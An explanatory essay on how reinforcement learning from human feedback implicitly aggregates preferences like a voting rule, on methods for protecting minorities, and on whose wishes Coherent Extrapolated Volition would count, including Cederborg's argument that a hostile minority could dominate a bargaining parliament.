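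Oddly, the result would be better if the students were less decisive. Suppose they chose with the randomness that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, and one unit of welfare equalled one point of score. Students who gain 1 from A would pick it 73% of the time, and students who lose 10 would almost never pick it, so A would get about 44% of the votes and lose. Random choices make the votes reflect a little of how much people care, but only up to a point, since a loss of 10 and a loss of 100 produce practically the same votes.

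Later steps in training can make the majority's advantage much larger. In their survey of alignment and social choice, Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take a majority vote on each comparison before they fit the reward model, which turns 60% support for A into 100%. Even without that step, if a chatbot starts out giving A and B equally often, training changes the odds of A over B to 1.5^k, where k is how hard the designers push for high scores. The chatbot then gives A 60% of the time when k is 1, 88% when k is 5, and 98% when k is 10.

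### The vote hidden in reward learning

With two answers, the reward model favors the one the majority prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with more than two, it ranks them by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that other training objectives of this kind also implicitly use voting rules.

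If we add an answer C, which explains the grant at tedious length, the 60% rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (no grant) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (grant explained) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (grant explained tediously) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model now scores B about 0.3 higher than A, although 60% of students still prefer A. The low-income students get their information only because somebody included a bad answer that everyone ranks below B. If C had instead been a slightly worse answer that left out the grant, A would have won by 80% to 40%.

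Borda tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them, which could help objectors. Whether it protects these students depends on which other answers the system generated, and language models generate many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies. Designers then have to decide when two answers are similar enough to count as one.

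### Two axioms that standard reward learning can break

Social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, judges voting rules by axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested reward learning against two:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one answer to another, the rule ranks it higher.
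- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, the rule returns that ranking.

They proved that when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, Bradley-Terry reward learning and a broad family of similar methods can violate both conditions. The failure of Pareto optimality is more surprising, since every standard voting rule satisfies it.

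Suppose a reward model scores answers only on humour and detail. Among the raters, 60% like humour but value detail four times as much as humour, while the other 40% dislike humour and don't care about detail. An editor makes one answer slightly less funny (−0.1) and slightly more detailed (+0.05). Both groups prefer the new version, the 60% because the added detail outweighs the lost humour (−0.1 + 4 × 0.05 = +0.1) and the 40% because it is less funny.

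But the reward model uses a single pair of weights for all its comparisons, and those weights depend mostly on the larger differences between other answers. With a set of six answers like the one in Ge and colleagues' proof, the fitted weights are about 0.22 for humour and 0.09 for detail. The new version's score changes by 0.22 × (−0.1) + 0.09 × 0.05, or about −0.02, so the reward model gives the higher score to the version that every rater rejected.

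The theorem shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it does. It also assumes that the features are fixed, whereas developers often train them along with the weights. However, Halpern and colleagues cite later work that extends the result to richer reward models. A reward model that could score every answer independently would follow Borda and respect unanimity. But reward models are meant to score answers that nobody has rated, and the failure comes from having to generalise to those answers.

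Ge and colleagues designed an alternative based on the Copeland rule, which ranks each option by how many others it beats in a majority vote. Their version fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the best-scoring answer that some set of weights can put there. It never ranks an answer above one that everyone prefers to it. The rule satisfies both axioms, but they didn't test it on a language model. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a practical algorithm that broke the axioms less often than Bradley-Terry on real and artificial data.

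When the only choices are A and B, pairwise majority consistency requires A. A designer could therefore satisfy both axioms and still hide the grant from the low-income students who need it.

### No ranking rule does everything

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet five desirable conditions at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists the conditions. The rule should accept any rankings people submit, produce a complete and consistent group ranking, and respect unanimous preferences. It should also rank any two options based only on how people rank those two, and it shouldn't let one person dictate the result.

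Borda breaks the condition that two options be ranked separately from the others, as answer C showed. Majority voting on each pair can break consistency by producing a cycle. If a third of people rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z, another third in the order Y, Z, X, and the rest in the order Z, X, Y, then two-thirds prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X.

A newer training method, Nash learning from human feedback, does not force such a cycle into a ranking. It searches for a model whose answers would win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against any other model's. With X, Y and Z, that model gives each answer a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that this method has the smallest worst-case loss of average welfare among methods that use only anonymous comparisons. When raters are decisive, that loss is at most about half the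 loss of standard reward learning. But the possible loss grows as raters become more decisive, because decisive votes show less about how much people care. In the grant example, where students always vote for what is better for them, Nash learning would choose A every time.

The economist Amartya Sen instead concluded from Arrow's theorem that rankings contain too little information. If one person's welfare could be compared with another's, some rules would meet all of Arrow's other conditions.

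### Why intensity is hard to use

If welfare can be compared between people, each vote in the grant example can be weighted by what the voter has at stake. A then gets 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and B gets 0.4 × 10 = 4, so B wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey that weighting votes this way always maximises total welfare when there are two options.

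The 1 and the 10 can be averaged only if they share a unit. Dividing all the low-income students' numbers by 20 reduces their loss to 0.5 each, so the average becomes 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.4, and A wins. Those students would still make the same choices, so no record of their choices could show which scale is right. Brain scans don't supply the unit either.

Economists and philosophers have looked for ways around this. One is to treat people as equally well off when they get what they most want, but then someone content with cheap food counts as no better off than someone who has caviar and would accept nothing less. Another is to ask people whose position they would rather be in, such as that of a richer student who reads an irrelevant paragraph or a poorer one who never hears of the grant. Philosophers call the answers extended preferences. People's answers may differ, however, and *Aggregating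 extended preferences* (2016) argues that this approach runs into a problem much like Arrow's.

A more practical approach is to compare resources instead of feelings. A student who misses a grant can lose thousands of dollars a year, while reading about one takes half a minute. We can tell which loss is larger without knowing how either person feels. This works well for money, health and legal rights, but helps little when one person finds an answer blasphemous and another finds it liberating.

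People can also exaggerate. If designers averaged the stakes that students reported, the 60% could report a gain of 10 instead of 1. The average would become 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2, and A would win. The 40% could respond by claiming a loss of 100. If the designers capped every reply at 10, everyone would have a reason to report a gain or loss of 10, and the procedure would be a majority vote again.

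Voters can use the same trick with rankings. In the Borda table, B beats A by 70% to 60%. If just over a third of the students who favour A pretend to think B is worse than the tedious answer C, B's score falls below 60% and A wins. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a lie like this will sometimes help the liar under any rule that has three or more possible winners, always names a single winner and has no dictator.

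To lie effectively, a rater usually needs to know roughly how others will vote. Someone paid to compare recipes has no reason to make that effort, but a campaigner has much more reason if she knows her ratings will shape what a national chatbot tells people about abortion. Giving stronger preferences more weight is risky even when people report them honestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that an AI that serves whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

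### Ways to protect a minority

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to a single reward model fitted to everyone's votes. The table shows what each would do in the grant example if the designers somehow knew the true stakes. The last column gives the change in average welfare compared with giving everyone B.

| Method | What the chatbot does | Change in average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward learning | Always gives A | −3.4 |
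| Avoiding answers that some people judge very bad | Always gives B | 0 |
| Putting the worst-off group first | Always gives B | 0 |
| Proportional mix | Gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, at random | −2.0 |
| Separate models | Gives A to the 60% and B to the 40% | +0.6 |

#### Modelling the spread of judgments

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. Designers can take a wide range as a sign that people may disagree. The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The training data did not label which comparisons were which. In one version of the method, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores when the researchers trained only on helpfulness,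 77% when they trained only on harmlessness, and 53% when they mixed the two.

They then judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, a standard reward model preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time, and the best cautious version did so 13% of the time. The cautious version's accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary questions fell only slightly, from 68% to 66%.

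An objector gets something close to a veto. That is valuable if she stands to lose her chance of college, but on abortion or religion someone hates almost every answer, so a cautious chatbot would tend towards saying nothing. The experiment also mixed two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people with different values. And because the method still learns from comparisons, it can show that students disagree about A without showing that one side loses ten times as much as the other gains.

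#### Putting the worst-off group first

A worst-off rule, also called max-min, picks the option under which the worst-off group does best. Souradip Chakraborty and his colleagues proposed a training method based on this rule, MaxMin-RLHF, in 2024. The rule gives a badly affected group strong protection, however small the group is, but only if the designers have identified it. For example, if they group students by age and not by income, they will not see that low-income students are doing badly.

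A rule that maximises the welfare of the worst-off can also leave everyone else much worse off. If one policy gives 99% of people a welfare of 10 and the rest 1, and another gives everybody 1.1, this rule picks the second. Halpern and colleagues describe a compromise called Nash welfare, which multiplies people's welfare instead of adding it. This favours equality without considering only the worst-off. For example, giving two people 2 each scores 4, while giving one 3 and the other 1 scores 3, even though the totals are equal.

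Such rules need to distinguish raters who are indifferent from raters who are sharply divided, which is impossible with only one comparison from each rater. According to the survey, two comparisons from each rater can be enough under mild conditions. Designers could get this information with little effort by recording which answers came from the same person.

#### Giving a minority its share

Proportional methods give a group whose members want the same things influence in proportion to its size. They work best when there are many decisions to make. If the public chose 100 principles for a chatbot by majority vote on each one, a united 60% could choose all of them, whereas under a proportional rule a united 40% would choose about 40. Bachmann and colleagues suggest applying methods for electing several winners at once to decisions in AI development.

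Halpern and some of his co-authors have a version of this for reward models. They fit a small set of reward models so that the set splits on each comparison in the same proportions as the population. In the grant example, one model with 60% of the weight would score A higher, and another with 40% would score B higher.

A proportional rule preserves the objectors' view, but a group's share of the answers isn't the same as its share of the benefit. If the chatbot picks a reward model at random each time, a low-income student has only a 40% chance of hearing about the grant in any one conversation, and a richer student has the same chance of reading about it needlessly. The rule also does little for a group too small to get a single principle, and it takes no account of what that group's members stand to lose.

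#### Separate models for separate users

Giving each group its own answer produces the best result in the table, because the richer students get their shorter answer and nobody misses the grant. But this requires information about which group each student belongs to. A student may not want to reveal her family's income, or may not realise that it matters. Chatbots that adapt to each user may also reinforce what people already think.

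Learning many people's preferences is expensive, so developers use AI models to predict what a person with a given profile would choose. The predictions are worse for some people than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose a way to decide whose real answers to pay for. Their method, welfare-aware preference acquisition, gives each possible question a priority of roughly

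error the answer would remove × the person's weight × (current accuracy + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Designers can raise the weight of people who matter most to the application, and lower ρ to favour people whose preferences the AI predicts badly. With ρ at 1, the AI's current accuracy for a person doesn't affect how much a question to them counts. With ρ at −5, a question to someone with a prediction score of 0.77 counts about 1.8 times as much as an equally informative question to someone with a score of 0.90.

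The researchers tested this on simulated people. They obtained real labels for 20% of the comparisons in one collection. Choosing those comparisons at random raised the labels' average accuracy score from 81.9 to 85.5, while choosing them with the researchers' method raised it to 90.4. For the worst-predicted tenth of people, the score was 81.8 with random choice and 87.5 with the method. Models trained on the resulting data, with extra priority for a chosen group and for badly predicted people, recovered 75–86% of the average improvement that a full set of real labels would have given.

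Deciding whom to favour mattered much less than the title suggests. Lowering ρ from 1 to −5, with equal weights, raised the score of the worst-predicted tenth by less than 0.3 points. Doubling a chosen group's weight raised the accuracy of its labels by 9–10 points. But in the two collections where Ding and colleagues compared trained models under four settings, the models' accuracy for the people in the training data varied by no more than 0.13 points on any measure. Most of the benefit seems to have come from finding the AI's mistakes rather than from deciding which people to prioritise when fixing them.

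"Welfare" in this method means how accurately the training data represent a person's choices. With perfect data in the grant example, the designers would know which students prefer B. A chatbot that answers each student separately could use that information, but one that gives everyone the same answer would still choose A if it followed the votes.

Separate models also can't settle decisions whose results everyone shares, such as how much a self-driving car may pollute.

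## Would people who object still be present after extrapolation?

Suppose a future AI has to decide whether to end inherited deafness by correcting the genes responsible before birth. Everyone will live in the same society afterwards, so the AI can't give each person a separate answer. Miriam was born deaf, and she objects. She expects that sign languages, and the communities built around them, would die out within a few generations. If the AI follows CEV, her objection could vanish in three ways:

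1. The designers never include her among the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates.
2. The AI includes her, but predicts that a Miriam who knew more and had thought for longer wouldn't object.
3. The idealised Miriam still objects, but other people's preferences outweigh hers.

When an objection is counted but outweighed, there is still a record of how many people objected and how strongly. If the AI leaves Miriam out, or counts only an idealised version of her who doesn't object, her objection is never recorded. The AI could then truthfully report that nobody's extrapolated wishes opposed the plan, even while Miriam was protesting against it.

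### Whose minds the AI starts from

Designers have to choose an extrapolation base, the set of beings whose minds the AI extrapolates. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) chose all living humans. He argues that the programmers are ordinary people with no right to a larger vote than anyone else. He imagines that al-Qaeda is writing the superintelligence and that its programmers sincerely fear making a mistake. He would advise them to extrapolate from the whole world instead of writing in their own creed. They would give him the same advice, because they could never persuade him to include only Muslims.

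Arbital adds a political argument for giving everyone alive equal weight. If Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated wishes and not Bob's, she can't expect Carol's support unless Carol's wishes happen to be closer to Alice's than to Bob's. Equal weight is a Schelling point, an option people can settle on because it stands out, and it gives them less reason to seize the project or fight over it. They can agree to it most easily before anyone knows the result, much as two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree on how to measure it.

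A reader commenting on Arbital's page doubts that equality stands out so clearly. A rich person could propose weighting people by their current influence, a traditionalist could propose including everyone who has ever lived, and a mother of many children could propose counting future generations. If the aim is to avoid conflict, equal weight is also an odd choice, because it takes influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators who could wreck the agreement. The natural bargain would give each of them enough influence to keep them from leaving.

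A real negotiation might well end that way. But it would give people influence according to how much trouble they could cause, so Miriam would get little and an uncontacted tribe would get none. The case for equality works better as an argument about fairness than as a prediction.

The builders could also extrapolate only their own wishes. If they ought to care about everyone else, they would presumably conclude so on reflection, and the AI would act on that conclusion. Arbital leaves animals out of the base for a similar reason. If animals matter, it argues, people's extrapolated wishes will protect them, and if they don't, including them would lock in a mistake. Arbital admits that this reasoning would equally justify leaving out everyone except the builders. Its remaining argument is the political one that people who were left out could protest and withdraw their support, while animals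 can't.

### Animals and people who don't exist yet

The ability to protest is a poor test of who deserves a say. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret imagines a CEV that extrapolates only from men. On reflection, men might decide that women's interests count as much as their own, and the scheme would then work out well. But hardly anyone would accept it, because women would be depending on men to reach that conclusion. Animals depend on humans in the same way, and factory farming suggests that humans can't be relied on to give animals' interests equal weight.

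Moret therefore proposes sentientist CEV, which extrapolates from every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, or able to have experiences that feel good or bad to it. His main worry is suffering on an enormous scale, which people might cause, for example, by spreading wildlife to other planets or by running vast numbers of simulated minds without caring whether they suffer. If the AI also extrapolated from the victims, their wish not to suffer would count directly.

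Arbital warns that extrapolated animals could have very strange preferences and outvote humans. Moret considers predators and replies that their victims' desire to avoid agony would be stronger. He also points out that Arbital includes young children and uncontacted tribes, who, like animals, can't protest or withdraw support. Arbital includes them because they will live in the future the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence if they were excluded, a simple boundary is easier to agree on, and ignoring powerless living people seems especially unfair. The first reason applies equally to animals, and the second makes a child's inclusion depend on having somebody powerful enough to complain.

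The number of animals is a harder problem for Moret than predators are. The world has roughly 20 quadrillion ants, or about 2.4 million for every person. Suppose designers think there is one chance in a thousand that an ant is sentient, and so count each ant as a thousandth of a person. Ants would still have about 2,400 times as much influence as humanity. Designers would have to discount them further for how weakly an ant wants things, and there is no agreed figure for that.

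Moret concludes that there are strong reasons to include sentient non-humans in CEV, but that other considerations may outweigh those reasons. A faulty version of sentientist CEV might create huge numbers of digital minds and misread their suffering, which could be worse than ordinary CEV. Pushing for sentientist CEV might also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off.

Moret suggests that the AI should always serve everyone who exists at the time, adding new beings to the base as they come into existence. He rejects the simpler rule of serving whoever will exist after the AI has acted, because the AI could then score well by creating enormous numbers of minds that are easy to please. His rule prevents this, but it would do little to help Miriam. If the AI ends inherited deafness, the deaf people who might have shared her objection will never exist, and the children who join the base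 afterwards will mostly be hearing and probably glad of it.

### Infants, disability and refusal

Including an infant doesn't settle what the AI should extrapolate. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old has no plan to become an adult human, because that plan is in her genes and her parents. If the AI gave a model of her mind only more knowledge and speed, the result might be a brilliant creature that never became a person in the usual sense. He therefore wants other people's extrapolated wishes to influence how infants develop. But the same baby would grow up to object to different things in a devout family than in an atheist one, so somebody has to choose which upbringing to extrapolate.

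A man with a severe cognitive disability may be unable to follow any argument about his care, yet be plainly terrified when strangers handle him. An idealised version of him who could weigh all the arguments wouldn't have his disability and might not share his terror. The AI would probably serve him better by modelling him with his actual abilities and working out what would frighten or comfort him, though this gives up most of the idealisation.

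One critic of CEV asks what it would mean to extrapolate a robot vacuum cleaner. With a bigger map and a better planner, it would clean every floor on Earth, but it would never evaluate whether cleaning was worth doing. People can sometimes revise their goals by reflecting on them. Nobody has a theory of which minds can do this, or of what a model of a person has to preserve for the revised goals to still be that person's. Without such a theory, designers can't tell whether an extrapolated infant or ant is a wiser version of the original or something they made up.

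Some people would refuse to let a machine model their minds. Yudkowsky says that if the AI predicted that humanity wouldn't want a machine to predict it, the attempt should end harmlessly. This works if enough people share the objection, but it doesn't protect a woman who refuses when her neighbours don't mind. The AI also has to model people to discover that they object to being modelled. If designers leave her out, they lose her other objections too. Modelling her anyway would override this objection in order to count the rest. They could instead use her public statements without idealising them, but then the AI would correct everyone's mistakes except hers.

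Yudkowsky raises the possibility that a sufficiently detailed model of a person would itself be a person. He would require the AI to use models that aren't conscious, but worries that this could make its predictions less accurate or bias them.

### Knowledge, arguments and self-understanding

Once someone is in the base, each of CEV's three improvements could remove her objection in a different way:

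- **More knowledge.** Miriam may have read that the gene treatment blinds some children. If this is false and is her only reason for objecting, the objection goes when she learns the truth.
- **More arguments.** She may never have considered whether sign languages could survive among hearing people. A good argument that they could might win her over.
- **More self-understanding and self-control.** In an example from Arbital, a man wants to ban green shoes and believes he is being public-spirited. If he could see all his emotions written out, he would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear them, and he would change his mind.

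The third direction is the least clear, because somebody has to decide which part of a person should control the others. Yudkowsky describes a man, Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says he wants to do it because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the murder out of Fred's extrapolated wishes. Most people would agree, partly because they already disapprove of murder.

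Yudkowsky's 2004 version also lets the modelled people influence one another, as if they had "grown up farther together". This seems sensible, since hardly anyone forms their values alone. But an idealised Miriam who spends decades among mostly hearing people may drop her objection only because few of them share it.

### When the idealised person stops objecting

The case for siding with the idealised person is clearest when the objection rests on a factual mistake, like the friend's belief that there was orange juice in the refrigerator. If Miriam objects only because she believes a false report about blindness, she would presumably want the AI to act on the truth.

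The argument also extends to some moral objections. Yudkowsky asks what Americans in 1800 would have thought of America in 2000. Many would have been horrified by the end of slavery, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. An AI built in 1800 that honoured every sincere objection might have preserved some of the worst features of that society, and people today are presumably wrong about something too.

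Yudkowsky nevertheless tells humans not to treat each other this way. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of running other people's lives. He thinks different precautions apply to an AI. This is reasonable only if the AI is much better at extrapolation, which an objector would dispute.

He measures an extrapolation by its "distance" from the living person. At a short distance, Miriam would readily agree once somebody explained. At a medium distance, she would agree only after long education and argument. At a long distance, she would find the conclusion incomprehensible. Under his first set of rules, distant selves have more power to prevent things than to make them happen, and the AI should be slow to say "yes" and "listen carefully for 'no'".

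These rules would help Miriam, but later in the same paper Yudkowsky decides that they belong to a possible finished society, and that the starting procedure should include them only if they don't make it too hard to revise. He also says he wouldn't object to a procedure that extrapolates far enough for people's wishes to agree. Suppose Miriam's objection would survive one year of simulated reflection but not fifty. A procedure that looks for agreement will tend to choose fifty. Yudkowsky would allow only a small search, and would let the AI fail if it found no agreement, but designers can still extend the extrapolation until objectors disappear.

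#### The order of the arguments

The result may also depend on what the AI improves first. Suppose it extrapolates the gay man raised to believe that homosexuality is a sin. If it first makes him more like the person he wishes he were, it removes his desire for men. If it first gives him more knowledge, it may remove his wish to lose that desire. The same man could therefore be extrapolated into two people who would object to each other's lives. Yudkowsky would let the AI try a second order if the first produced no agreement between people, but the AI would have no reason to try one if the first order had produced agreement by turning objectors into people who agree.

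The order in which a person considers arguments could matter too. If Miriam first hears from deaf adults who love their lives, the medical case may strike her as an insult. Those same adults may sound defensive to her if she first hears from parents who wanted their children to hear them sing.

Yudkowsky proposes running the extrapolation in different ways and measuring how much the results vary, which he calls "spread". Where they vary a lot, the AI should leave people's options open. This is a good rule, but someone still has to decide how to count a person whose results vary. Suppose that out of 1,000 simulated reflections, Miriam drops her objection in 700 and keeps it in 300. The AI could count her as three-tenths of an objector, as someone with no settled view, or as a full objector because a reasonable line of thought leads there. Someone also has to choose which 1,000 reflections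 to simulate, and a different selection could reduce the 700 to 400.

### Would the idealised Miriam still be Miriam?

Philosophers were debating idealised selves long before anyone proposed giving them control of an AI. On an ideal-adviser theory, what is good or right depends on what suitably improved people would prefer. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler, 2016) describes several versions. In Roderick Firth's 1952 version, the adviser knows every non-moral fact, can imagine anything, and is consistent, disinterested and dispassionate. Miriam's objection would be unlikely to survive this idealisation, because much of it consists of love for a particular community, and becoming dispassionate would remove that love before she heard any argument.

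Peter Railton's account keeps more of the actual person. To find what is good for someone, he imagines a fully informed version of her and asks what that version would want her to want in her actual circumstances. A woman idealised into a wine expert may prefer a rare burgundy, but she will pick the cheap bottle for her ordinary self, who can't taste the difference. This works well for advice about one person's life, but an AI deciding the future of deafness is also choosing the circumstances people will live in.

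The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that a fully informed adviser may be impossible. To compare lives fairly, she would have to know what living each one is like, and some of that knowledge can't be combined. For example, part of what it is like to live in a sheltered religious community is not knowing the alternatives. If the adviser samples the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next and then remembers them all at once, it isn't clear why her reaction should be trusted.

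Sobel also worried that a perfected self might see her ordinary self the way people see someone with a terrible brain injury, and conclude that she would be better off dead. A comment on Arbital's page suggests giving the perfected self only knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time. She would then see her ordinary self as misinformed rather than hopeless. The restriction seems wise for Miriam too. If idealising her includes giving her hearing, the idealised Miriam may see deafness as an injury, and the AI will have assumed the answer it was meant to find.

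Connie Rosati, another philosopher, asked in 1995 why anyone should accept such an adviser's authority. She argued that absorbing so much information would change a person's character, and that it isn't enough to say the adviser used to be you. Rosati later proposed that an idealised self's wishes count towards a person's good only if the person, thinking clearly under ordinary conditions, would care what that self wanted for her. Yudkowsky similarly requires the AI to extrapolate people in the way they would wish. But he leaves this judgment to the AI's extrapolation, while Rosati leaves it to someone much closer to the living Miriam.

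The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that CEV would amount to replacing humanity with an enhanced version of it. Moret replies that the AI would improve only its models of people and leave their brains alone. That is a good answer to the fear of dying, but the AI would still use the model's verdict in place of Miriam's, and she never agreed to that. Moret also says that the models' ethical views would necessarily be better justified than ours. That would be true if the idealisation worked, but an objector may doubt that it would.

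It would matter less whose idealised self the AI consulted if all idealised selves reached the same conclusions. Adler notes that some ideal-adviser theorists seem to expect this, but he also works out what follows if the advisers disagree. With three or more options and no limit on how the advisers may disagree, a few standard conditions leave only one way to combine their moral rankings, which he calls the Unanimity Rule. Under this rule, one option ranks above another only if no adviser prefers the second. Miriam's idealised self alone could then stop the AI from calling the end of deafness an improvement. She would have much more protection than under CEV, but the rule would often give no verdict, and it wouldn't help her if her idealised self no longer objected.

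### Checking an answer nobody has given

Researchers can test a prediction about what Miriam will choose next month by waiting a month, and they can test a brain signature for pain by applying a hot plate. They can't test an extrapolated value this way, because the idealised Miriam doesn't exist, and surveys and scans measure only the present one. If she agrees with the AI's prediction, this is some evidence for it. If she disagrees, the AI's defenders can say that she hasn't reflected enough, so almost nothing she does could show that the extrapolation was wrong.

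Designers can test the short steps of extrapolation. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of people answer questions, read balanced briefings, discuss them with one another and experts, and then answer again. An AI could predict the second set of answers from the first. If designers also gave groups the same briefings in different orders, they could measure how much the order affects the answers. Accurate predictions over a weekend would be encouraging, but only weak evidence that an AI could predict how people's views would change over fifty simulated years.

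Historical changes in opinion allow longer tests. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Designers could give an AI only material from before 1958 and see whether it predicted the change. But many of the people surveyed in 1958 had died by 2021, so much of the shift came from new people rather than from reflection. And as Arbital says, not every change is an improvement, so an AI that forecast public opinion perfectly would predict moral decline as well as moral progress.

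Another check is to try cases with obvious answers. Arbital says that designers should suspect the method if it finds no shared wish to avoid destruction by an AI that turns everything into paperclips. This check would catch a badly broken extrapolation, but not one that correctly found a shared wish to survive and was still wrong about Miriam.

The critic who raised the robot vacuum cleaner doubts that designers can judge an extrapolation by its results, since real wisdom and nonsense might look equally alien. Suppose designers who believed in astrology built a simulated world for people to reflect in, and adjusted it until it matched their beliefs. The people inside would find that the planets ruled their lives, and centuries of careful thought would make them more certain of it. The critic also asks why an AI should act on an extrapolated person's wants and not her dreams. Designers need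 a reason even though wants seem obviously better, because that reason would tell them which wants, and which model of the person, to trust.

Yudkowsky's safeguard is a Last Judge, one person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who looks at the predicted future and answers yes or no. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn only the answer and can't keep adjusting the system until they like the result. It also describes giving a vote to the extrapolated wishes of everyone who contributed to the project, weighted by contribution, mainly in case most of humanity turned out to be selfish. But the AI would produce that vote by the same method that produced the result being checked, so a flaw in the method could corrupt both.

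A living judge avoids this problem but has to tell whether something horrifying in the future is a mistake or progress, with no more reflection than any other living person. Yudkowsky thinks any good distant future is certain to contain something that horrifies people today. An example on Arbital has ancient Greeks rejecting a future because it had no glorious deaths in battle. The judge is also only one person, and a hearing judge could fail to notice that a peaceful, prosperous world had no deaf people in it.

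## Could a few hostile people outweigh everyone else's objections?

If Miriam's idealised self still objected to ending inherited deafness, billions of people who wanted to end it could outvote her. But Arbital says CEV isn't necessarily a majority vote, because a few people with a strong preference can outweigh many people with a weak one. For example, most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world run by a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly opposes the cruelty should be able to stop it.

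A passionate minority can stop cruelty this way only if the majority has little to gain from it. Arbital also imagines that 90% of people, even on reflection, would enjoy owning artificial people as slaves. If they enjoyed it enough, they would outweigh the other 10%. The opposite danger, which took longer to notice, is that a procedure that lets a passionate minority stop cruelty may also let a cruel minority demand it.

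### How the parliament works

Arbital's reassurance relies on the parliamentary model, which Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord developed for a different problem, how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is true. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how much she believes it, and she does what the parliament decides.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She is 40% confident that only human welfare matters, 30% confident in a view that counts pigs but not clams, 10% confident in one that counts all animals, and 20% confident that eating pork is always wrong. In a parliament of 100 delegates, the pie starts with 40 votes, and no other view has as many. But most delegates strongly object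 to the pie, some strongly object to the clams, and none strongly objects to the curry. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry.

The delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a small group's votes then carry some risk for everyone else, so the others have a reason to offer that group a compromise in return for changing its votes. The option with the most votes actually wins, so a fringe option can't win by luck. Real politicians would realize there is no lottery, but these delegates are imaginary, so Newberry and Ord can stipulate that they don't.

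In the version for CEV, each delegate represents a person's extrapolated wishes. Suppose animal-rights activists make up 1% of the population. Everyone else would get 1 unit of value from their ideal future, and cruelty to animals accounts for only 0.001 of it. If the activists won the lottery, they would spend the whole future on animals and leave everyone else with 0. For the other 99%,

value of the lottery = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

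value of a deal that bans cruelty = 1 − 0.001 = 0.999

The deal is better for them and probably for the activists too, since the activists get the thing they care about most for certain instead of a 1% chance of getting everything. But they have to use their bargaining power to get it, which Arbital describes as fair.

### A minority that wants to do harm

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg (2023) asks what would happen if a small minority wanted other people to suffer. He imagines fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. They aren't bluffing to get a better deal, so a ban on blackmail wouldn't stop them. Cederborg also assumes that the AI extrapolates everyone perfectly and that every delegate represents their person faithfully, so the problem can't come from a mistake in either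 step.

The heretics' delegates believe there is a small chance that the fanatics will win the lottery and impose the maximum punishment. They can remove that chance only by offering something the fanatics would prefer to the lottery, such as a guaranteed lesser punishment. If the maximum punishment is bad enough, the heretics' delegates will make that offer, and almost the whole parliament will vote for the lesser punishment.

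Yudkowsky put numbers on this in a note he added to Arbital's page in 2023. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. For the other 99%,

value of the lottery = 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

They would accept any certain outcome worth more than −0.01. The hostile 1% could therefore "steal the entire future", as Yudkowsky says, because a future that leaves everyone else with nothing is worth 0.

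More generally, if a fraction p of people are hostile, the lottery is worse than nothing for everyone else when

harm of hell / benefit of the best future > (1 − p) / p

If one person in a hundred is hostile, hell has to be more than 99 times as bad as the best future is good, and if one in a million is, about a million times as bad. Cederborg argues that an AI clever enough to run the parliament could always find something bad enough. A reader reviewing his post suggests imagining five people, one of them a sadist, deciding about cake and spanking. By the same formula, the spanking only has to be more than four times as bad as the cake is good.

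Newberry and Ord hoped that the parliament would resist fanatical moral theories, because a theory doesn't get more delegates for holding that the stakes are enormous. That is still true here, but the hostile minority's power comes from how much everyone else has to lose.

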